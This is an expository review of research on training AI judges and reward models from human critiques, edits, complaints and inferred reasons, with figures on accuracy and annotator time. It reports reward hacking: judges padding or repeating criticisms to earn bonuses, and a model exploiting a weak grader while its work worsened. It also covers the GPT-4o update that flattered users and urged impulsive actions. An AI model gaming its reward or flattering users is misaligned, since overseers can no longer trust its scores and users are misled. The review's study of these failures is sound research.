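*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI judges give a flawed critique when their verdict is right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26% of these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a small judge with 7 billion parameters in 44%. In one example, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the better organized one. The human annotator preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

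These shares may be too high, because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't resemble the human one, even if it identified a different but genuine fault. But when they tested this measure on 49 critiques they had graded by hand, it matched their grades 92% of the time. A cheaper AI model, which they used during training, matched them 86% of the time. Without the human critique for comparison, the cheaper model's judgments of whether a critique was sound matched their grades only 49% of the time.

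Wang and colleagues then trained judges to write critiques like the human ones. A judge's reward depends on its verdict and its critique:

| Output | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Not in the required format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, critique unlike the human one | 1 |
| Right verdict, critique like the human one | 1 + λ |

The bonus λ is a number between 0 and 1. To decide whether a judge earns it, another AI model lists the main points of both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made (*P*) and the share of the human's points that the judge made (*R*):

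F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The judge gets the bonus only if its F1 score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the annotator made two points. A judge that makes one of them and nothing else has *P* = 1 and *R* = 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it adds two points that the annotator didn't make, *P* falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.4, so it gets no bonus.

The researchers first tried using *R* alone, but judges learned to list as many faults as possible, which made them more likely to include the right ones. Even with F1, judges trained for long enough started to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the comparing model to check for repetition.

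During training, the judge evaluates each pair eight times, and evaluations that earn more reward than the average for that pair become more likely. If only verdicts count and all eight are right, every evaluation earns a reward of 1, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. With the bonus, it can still learn which critiques were better.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. When the researchers gave the bonus on some pairs and used only verdicts on the rest, the judge did worse than with no critiques, which they attribute to inconsistent rewards. They then trained another model on the pairs with human critiques to estimate the bonus for the others. This model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because the judge's critiques change. In a smaller test with this model, human critiques on half of the pairs worked about as well as human critiques on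 all of them. A developer may therefore need stated reasons for only some of its labels.

The table compares a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way with one that differed only in learning from verdicts alone.

| | Verdicts only | Verdicts and critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Coding problems solved when the judge picks from eight answers | 75.0% | 86.0% |
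| Math problems solved when the judge picks from eight answers | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Wins when each judge trains a chatbot and the two chatbots compete | 39.4% | 52.3% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for their judge on the seven benchmarks, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. Using the second average, the gain from critiques is just under 2 points instead of more than 3. The gain in the chatbot contest was much larger, though AI models picked the winners.

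These results are also evidence about whether people's stated reasons are their real ones. The critiques helped the judge predict labels on benchmarks for which it had seen no human critiques. If annotators had invented reasons unrelated to what makes a response better, imitating them shouldn't have helped.

### Learning from one or two sentences

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, also used the HelpSteer3 collection of human preferences but did not compare critiques. They gave one model two roles. As the student, it receives two responses and writes an evaluation. As the teacher, it also receives the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of the label. At each word of the student's evaluation, the teacher's probabilities for the next word show how the evaluation might have continued if the student's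 input had included that explanation. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

This method concentrates training on the words where a judge chooses its criteria, whereas a single reward for the verdict treats every word of an evaluation alike. In a sample of 102 evaluations, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the text but accounted for 44% of the difference between student and teacher.

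The annotator's reason can make the teacher's prediction of the next word either more or less certain than the student's. When an annotator had called a response "difficult to read", the teacher put almost all its probability on readability as the next criterion, while the student did not strongly favor any criterion. For a pair of stories, the student gave originality a probability of 83%. The annotator had stressed facts that a reader could verify, so the teacher spread its probability more widely, over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

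Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind of lesson teaches a judge to memorize particular words, and that the second kind teaches it to consider more criteria. They measured the change in uncertainty as

Δ*H* = *H*(without the reason) − *H*(with the reason),

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities for the next word, which is high when many words are likely. They then trained only on the 30% of positions in each evaluation with the lowest Δ*H* and ignored the other 70%. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that the judges hadn't trained on.

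| | Verdicts only | Reasons, all positions | Reasons, selected positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, 4-billion-parameter judge | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Overall, 30-billion-parameter judge | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Chat (30 billion) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (30 billion) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Math, on the benchmark RewardBench 2 (30 billion) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |

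For the larger judge, reasons made no overall difference until the researchers selected which positions to ignore, and even then the gain depended on how many they ignored. Ignoring 30% of positions gave 80.6% and ignoring 50% gave 80.7%, both barely above training on verdicts. Ignoring 70% gave the best result of the settings they report on these same benchmarks, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

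Reasons helped most with chat and factuality, where a judge has to decide what matters, but hurt results on one of the two math tests. Developers probably have little use for annotators' reasons when judging math, because a program can check the result.

The annotators' sentences also did better than guidance written by an AI. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a list of grading criteria for every pair, on average 7.7 times as long as the annotator's reason. The smaller judge reached 77.7% with these lists and 79.0% with the annotators' sentences. The researchers suggest that the lists included criteria that had little to do with the preference. A list of criteria is a different kind of text from a reason, so this result doesn't show that people write better reasons than an AI.

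While preparing the data, Hong and colleagues found that about 35% of the HelpSteer3 pairs they had kept were exact duplicates. About 918 of roughly 1,553 distinct validation pairs also appeared in the training set. HelpSteer3 is one of the seven benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If they trained their judges on the uncleaned version, the training data included many of the test questions. This would hardly affect their main result, because critiques improved average accuracy on the other six benchmarks by about as much.

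### Comments from an expert during training

Wang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues trained on comments that annotators had already written. Developers can also collect new comments during training, when the model's outputs start to go wrong in new ways. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using tasks where no program can check the answer. They trained a model against a cheap AI grader until the model started to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so that its grades kept rising while an expert would have said its work was getting worse. Then they collected new comments from the expert, updated the grader and continued training.

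Ye and Benton ran two experiments, training the small model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI safety research. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They first had the expert score every output during training, which took on the order of 100,000 scores, and treated the resulting improvement as 100%.

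| How the grader used the expert's comments | Improvement, stories | Improvement, research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As instructions in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| As training data | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For the research plans, putting the expert's guidance in the prompt did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Training on the comments worked well for both tasks. In the story experiment, a grader trained only on the expert's scores failed much faster, and the model began to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. Training on comments alone reached about 80%, as much as training on comments and scores together.

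The grader that learned from comments also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the one that learned from scores produced just a number. Some of the difference may come from that reasoning rather than the comments. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

These savings are measured in expert samples, with a bare score and a long review each counting as one, and an AI produced all of them. An AI expert can write a page of criticism in seconds, but a novelist might need half an hour. For the stories, reaching 100% took a third as many samples with comments as with scores, so a human expert would save time only if writing a comment took less than three times as long as giving a score. For the research plans, the limit would be ten times as long.

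### When a comment spreads too far

A comment is most valuable when it applies to cases nobody has labeled yet, but a model may apply it too broadly. For example, a model asked not to use emojis in emails to a user's boss may also stop using them in messages to her friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that just adding such a comment to a model's prompt leads to this overgeneralization. With existing training methods, the models that followed a comment most closely also tended to change most where it didn't apply.

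Their remedy needs only one sentence from a person. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the comment applies, and others that look related but to which it doesn't apply. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first group in line with the comment. For the shop reviewer's sentence about electronics, the training data might look like this:

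| Customer's question | Does the 30-day comment apply? | What the model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can I return this laptop? | Yes | Prefer the revised answer to the original |
| How long is the laptop's warranty? | No, but it looks related | Keep the original answer |
| When do you open on Sunday? | No | Keep the original answer |

Training minimizes the sum of three losses,

*L* = *L*_prefer(applies) + λ₁ *L*_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ *L*_keep(looks related),

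where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the model has to preserve its old behavior. Stephan and colleagues report that models trained this way followed comments about as well as models with the comment in their prompt, and overgeneralized 30% less.

But GPT-4 has to infer which products the comment covers. This is clear from "Electronics have thirty days", while "thirty days, not sixty" could apply to every product in the shop. Filling in a text box with the products her correction covers would take the reviewer a few more seconds and might prevent hundreds of wrong replies about clothing.

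Later methods reduce the risk by tying each reason to the case it came from. Hong and colleagues show the teacher an annotator's sentence only for the pair it explains, and Wang and colleagues compare each human critique only with the judge's critiques of the same two responses. Nobody has to decide which other cases a comment applies to, but the comment no longer works as a general rule, so the judge has to infer from many examples what generalizes.

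A judge trained on stated reasons can still rely on a narrow set of criteria. When Hong and colleagues trained on all positions, their judge used fewer distinct criteria than when they left out the positions where the reason had made the teacher more certain. A judge that learned to apply the criterion "readability" from annotators' complaints about long sentences may also apply it to a legal contract, where accuracy matters more.

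Comments can also be wrong. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, methods that keep the whole critique give a model the most information, but the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are mistaken. A wrong preference label misleads a reward model about one pair, but if a reviewer misremembers the return limit and writes it down as a rule, the method of Stephan and colleagues will generate a whole set of wrong examples from it. A shop that trains on written rules should have someone check each rule against the returns policy before training on it.

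### Labels and reasons in equal time

If a label takes 30 seconds and a label with a reason takes 90, an annotator can produce 120 plain labels or 40 with reasons in an hour. A reason is then worth collecting only if it improves the model more than two extra labels would. In general, if a label with a reason takes *k* times as long as a plain one, the reason has to improve the model more than *k* − 1 extra labels would.

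How much two further labels are worth depends on how many the developer already has. Accuracy often rises by a similar amount each time the number of labels doubles, so a thousand more labels matter less to a developer who has a million. If each doubling adds *g* points of accuracy and reasons add *r* points, reasons are the better use of time when

*r* > *g* × log₂ *k*.

In the movie-review experiment, accuracy without highlights was 86.9% with 800 reviews and 88.5% with 1,600, so *g* was 1.6. With highlights on all 800, accuracy was 89.3%, so *r* was 2.4. If highlighting doubles the time per review, *k* is 2 and highlighting helps more than labeling extra reviews, since 2.4 is more than 1.6. If it triples the time, highlighting helps slightly less, because 1.6 × log₂ 3 is about 2.5. The 2.5 figure assumes that accuracy would keep rising by the same amount per doubling beyond 1,600 reviews.

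But the developer doesn't have to ask for a reason every time. With highlights on only 400 of the 800 reviews, accuracy was still 89.2%. If a label takes 30 seconds and a label with highlights takes 90, this would take 400 × 30 + 400 × 90 = 48,000 seconds, the same as 1,600 plain labels. Spending that time on plain labels alone gives 88.5%, so asking for highlights on half the reviews gives higher accuracy even when highlighting triples the time.

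This lead amounts to between one and two reviews on a test set of 200, and Zaidan and colleagues didn't test whether it could be due to chance. They also timed four people, not including the researcher whose highlights trained the program. Three of them took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long when they highlighted phrases. The fourth took 4.5 times as long, and at that rate, highlighting half the reviews would take more time than labeling all 1,600 without highlights.

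The best timing data for written comments come from the 2023 summarization experiment by Scheurer and colleagues. Annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. The same annotator did all three tasks for each post and may have read the post only once, so each task might take longer on its own.

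At these speeds, 5,000 comments take about 253 hours and 5,000 choices about 85. The reward model trained on choices led to better summaries than the comments did, in a third of the annotator time, although it needed 64 attempts per post. Annotators could have made almost 15,000 choices in 253 hours, but the researchers didn't test a reward model trained on that many. Writing the ideal summaries took about 272 hours, only slightly longer than writing the comments. The comments had a small lead over the ideal summaries, but it could be due to chance.

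The newer experiments leave out annotator time:

| | Time with a reason, compared with a plain label | What the experiment held equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zaidan and colleagues | 1.6 to 4.5 times as long | Number of reviews |
| Scheurer and colleagues (2023) | A comment alone took 3 times as long as a choice | Number of posts |
| Wang and colleagues | Not reported, but they call critiques expensive | Number of labels |
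| Hong and colleagues | Not reported, but they say reasons take little extra work | Number of labels |
| Ye and Benton | No human annotators | Nothing; they counted expert samples |

Wang et al. and Hong et al. both used reasons from HelpSteer3, but they give opposite accounts of how much effort it takes to provide reasons. Either could be right, because some kinds of reason, such as a copied excerpt, take far less time to give than others.

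If each critique in Wang and colleagues' experiment took 60 seconds to write, the 36,255 critiques took about 604 hours. In that time, annotators could have produced about 72,500 more labels at 30 seconds each, increasing the training set by 44%. The critiques raised average accuracy by just under 2 points. It is unknown whether the extra labels would have done as well.

A developer could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning annotators to give plain labels, labels with a reason every time, or labels with a reason in a random tenth of cases, and paying them all for the same number of hours. It would then train one model on each group's work and compare the models on new cases labeled by experts. This would also capture any effect of writing reasons on the labels themselves. HelpSteer3's annotators had to explain their choices, so even a judge trained only on their verdicts may have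 benefited from the extra care they took.

An equal-time comparison of corrections in live use would also need to count the corrections that reviewers skip when they must give a reason. Paid annotators label every pair they see, but a reviewer can avoid giving a reason by accepting the draft. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, requiring a reason would leave developers with 42 fewer corrections to learn from, however quickly reviewers wrote the reasons.

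## What can be learned from corrections given without reasons

If the shop lets its reviewer reject drafts with one click, it will probably get more corrections, but its developers will have to work out the reasons for them. They can look at what she changed, what she typed next, or patterns across thousands of choices. They could also skip this step and train the model to get fewer rejections, but a model can do that by pleasing people instead of improving.

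### Thumbs up for flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

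OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. For example, if the primary signal scores a frank answer 6 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 5 points higher, training favors the frank answer only while the thumbs signal has less than 6/11, or about 55%, of the weight.

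An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show that the thumbs data alone caused the flattery or that reasons would have prevented it. A user who enjoyed the praise might have written "supportive and encouraging", and training on that comment would have made the model flatter people more. Reasons would have helped only if somebody had read the comments and noticed how many users liked the model because it agreed with them.

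Some expert testers also warned OpenAI before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they gave no clear reason and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. A rule that counted only well-explained objections would have dismissed these testers too. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

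### Reading a preference from an edit

When a user edits a draft, developers can compare the two versions. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model turn this comparison into a written description of what the user wanted. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it.
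2. If the edit is large enough, GPT-4 writes a short description of a preference that would explain it.
3. The system stores the description along with a representation of the source document.
4. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to GPT-4's instructions.

One draft, written by GPT-4, described Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic, in paragraphs. The user, also simulated by GPT-4, turned it into a list with entries such as "Capital: San Felipe de Puerto Plata". The edit suggests that the user wants short bullet points. The researchers had assigned the user a preference for each type of document, and the one for this type was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". By the 124th document, CIPHER's description of the preference for encyclopedia articles was "Concise and factual writing style,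 bullet-point formatting". An early version of the description had also mentioned a question-and-answer style, which the user wanted only for movie reviews.

The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user changed over 200 documents, using the best version of each method.

| | Summaries | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Earlier edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
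| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference in the instructions | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER, which infers a user's preferences from her edits, cut editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Stating the preferences outright cut it by 86% and 94%. A user who could sum up her taste in five words would therefore save far more work by typing them once for each kind of document. But the user in this test was simulated and had only preferences that fit in a few words. Real people may not be able to describe theirs so neatly.

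A description can also reduce editing without being very accurate. In the version of CIPHER whose emails needed the fewest edits, the descriptions best matched the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gao and colleagues found that the method often missed that the user wanted brevity. When other methods inferred a single preference for all documents, the user edited summaries more than with no learning at all.

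### Edits that add new information

Developers can also train a model directly on the edited texts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies ways to do this and assumes that the edits are reasonably good, since users have a stake in solving their own problems. But an edit can be right for the user and still teach the model a bad habit. For example, a doctor might improve an AI-drafted note by adding a new lab result that the AI didn't have. A model trained to write the edited note from the original information learns to make up lab results.

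*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes in a sample of 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial AI system contain at least one change that the system's inputs didn't support. Because real edits of this kind aren't public, the researchers had GPT-5.5 simulate them on AI summaries of hospital stays, using details from clinicians' own summaries. They then trained three small models on the edited versions.

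The trained models included more of what clinicians would have written, but they also made more unsupported statements. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. The researchers had GPT-5.5 undo every clinical edit that the patient's earlier notes didn't support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on all edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

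This filter only has to determine whether the model could have known what a clinician added, not why she added it. Jeong and colleagues had less success separating general improvements from personal style. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and all three experts agreed with one another on only 16. The clinician who made the edit could say which it was with one click, if she took care to choose the right menu entry.

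### Complaints that nobody asked for

Like developers using coding agents, chatbot users often say what was wrong because they want a better answer. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 messages users sent after receiving an answer. About 82% expressed no clear opinion and 17% were negative, so a model that learns from such messages learns mostly from complaints. Some complaints were unjustified, such as those about the chatbot correctly refusing a sensitive request.

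Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages without first sorting them into good and bad feedback. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers then calculate how probable each word of the original answer would have been if the model had seen the complaint in advance. Each word gets the score

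*A* = ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it).

Suppose the model gave a 60% probability to continuing after "YES", and the complaint lowers this to 5%. The score is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes the continuation less likely. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 90%, the score for "YES" is about +0.25, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. Hong and colleagues' judges learned from annotators' explanations in a similar way, but here the explanation is a message the user wanted to send anyway.

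The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated collection. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult math and coding questions. The other two models changed little on most tests. The users had been talking to older OpenAI models, so their complaints were about answers the trained models hadn't written.

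Other researchers have been more doubtful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute part of this reputation to the AI judges that evaluate the results. They had models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

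An AI judge also decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers (kappa 0.24). A model that has read a complaint can also satisfy it more easily, even if the complaint is mistaken. The other test is more convincing because the researchers planted the errors themselves and the judge agreed well with people (kappa 0.81). In that test, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

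Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at planted errors that Gemini had fixed only when it saw the feedback. An AI judge compared the revisions Gemini made with and without the feedback, and preferred the one with the fix in just 55% of these cases. A developer who relied on that judge could conclude that user feedback was useless and stop collecting it.

Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may still want bacon. An AI model that screened the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

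### Finding reasons in thousands of choices

A preference label comes with no edit or message to read, but developers can look for what the winning responses have in common. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) did this by prompting a language model to derive principles that explain people's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a more statistical method:

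1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other for each pair.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features that describe these differences, using about four for each pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

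The researchers applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. The losing refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. When the researchers reversed 1,000 of these labels and trained a reward model on the result, its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels. They found and repaired this fault without asking users for reasons, and the repair didn't harm the model's other abilities.

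The features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset, Community Alignment, also contained annotators' written explanations, which the method never used. An AI judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. If explanations without a real match still matched by chance 33.3% of the time, only about 41% of all the explanations would have a real match (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.604). The others may have been vague, inaccurate, or about something the features missed.

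Even where the two match, both could be wrong about the cause, since people misreport their reasons and the features only correlate with choices. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A developer who saw only the 34-point figure might infer instead that the annotators didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them were politically left-leaning or centrist. If a few annotators had written "off topic", the reason would have been clear.

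The method also can't detect a preference for something that both responses lack. If neither draft apologizes for a late delivery, the reviewer's choice between them can't show that she wanted an apology, though she could say so in one sentence. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations are unlikely to capture correctness. The method would therefore miss an error like the shop's wrong return limit.

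### Guesses that a person can correct

A system can also show people its guess at their reason and let them correct it, which takes less effort than writing a reason from scratch. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably wanted smaller classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically.

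One system asks a language model why someone might choose each of many options, then groups the answers into named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies. After each choice a person makes, it shows her what it has inferred about her preferences on three of these dimensions. If she picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, it might infer that she loves emotional films. If she picked it for its historical setting, she can change "love" to "indifferent".

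The system then looks for the weights *θ* that minimize

(misfit with her choices) + (λ/2)‖*θ*‖² + (μ/2)‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖²,

where *θ̄* contains the weights implied by her corrections. The second term discourages extreme weights, and μ sets how much her corrections count. Each new choice adds to the first term, so the corrections matter less as choices accumulate.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies, with 20 choices each. The table shows the change in how accurately the system predicted choices it hadn't trained on.

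| | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, no corrections | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Further change when people could keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Further change when people could adjust each inference on a five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The largest gains came from the language model's general knowledge of why people choose things, which required nothing extra from participants. Corrections helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report how much time the corrections took, so a few extra choices might have worked as well.

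In every version, people preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even for movies in the keep-or-remove version, where the corrections didn't improve predictions. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an inference is right. If people can explain a choice they never made, they may also accept a plausible reason that wasn't theirs.

### Clicks from careless users

All these methods work better if people pay attention when they click. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, but nobody checks whether they read both. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one of them known to be better. Attentive users should pick the better model's answers more often, while careless ones should pick each about half the time. In their formula,

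P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

μ is now the share of comparisons that the better model wins among attentive people, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time and one with η = 0.2 picks it 54% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, uses this to estimate each user's η, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Developers then train only on labels from users above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

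Clicks alone can't separate η from μ. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it by labeling a few dozen examples. Even then, the system needs a long history for each user. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user needs about 25 comparisons before the expected 70% is two standard errors above the 50% expected from random clicking, and if μ is 0.6, she needs about 100.

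A careful user with unusual taste may also keep choosing the "worse" model, and the formula will classify her as careless. The filter wouldn't stop flattery either, because someone can read two answers closely and still prefer the one that praises her.

### Too few corrections to infer from

Rare errors are the hardest to learn about from unexplained corrections. Suppose an AI system makes one dangerous kind of mistake in every 10,000 medical notes, and doctors always reject the note when it happens. Developers would need about 50,000 notes to collect five examples. If they compare these five on 32 features, each present in half of all notes, they can expect about one irrelevant feature to appear in all five by chance (32 × 1/2⁵ = 1). With 1,000 features, they can expect about 31. If a doctor writes "she is allergic to penicillin" after the first mistake, developers have a possible cause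 to check that day.

A language model could suggest a reason from the first rejected note, and it might well be right, but it would be relying on the same information it had when it made the error. If the doctor knew about the allergy only from talking to the patient, the model couldn't find it in its inputs.

Inferred reasons can also make records misleading. If a loan officer turns down an applicant whom the AI had approved, a language model can find a missed payment in the file and enter it as the reason, even though the officer may never have seen it. An auditor who reads that entry will think the officer refused the loan because of the missed payment, unless the record marks the reason as a guess.
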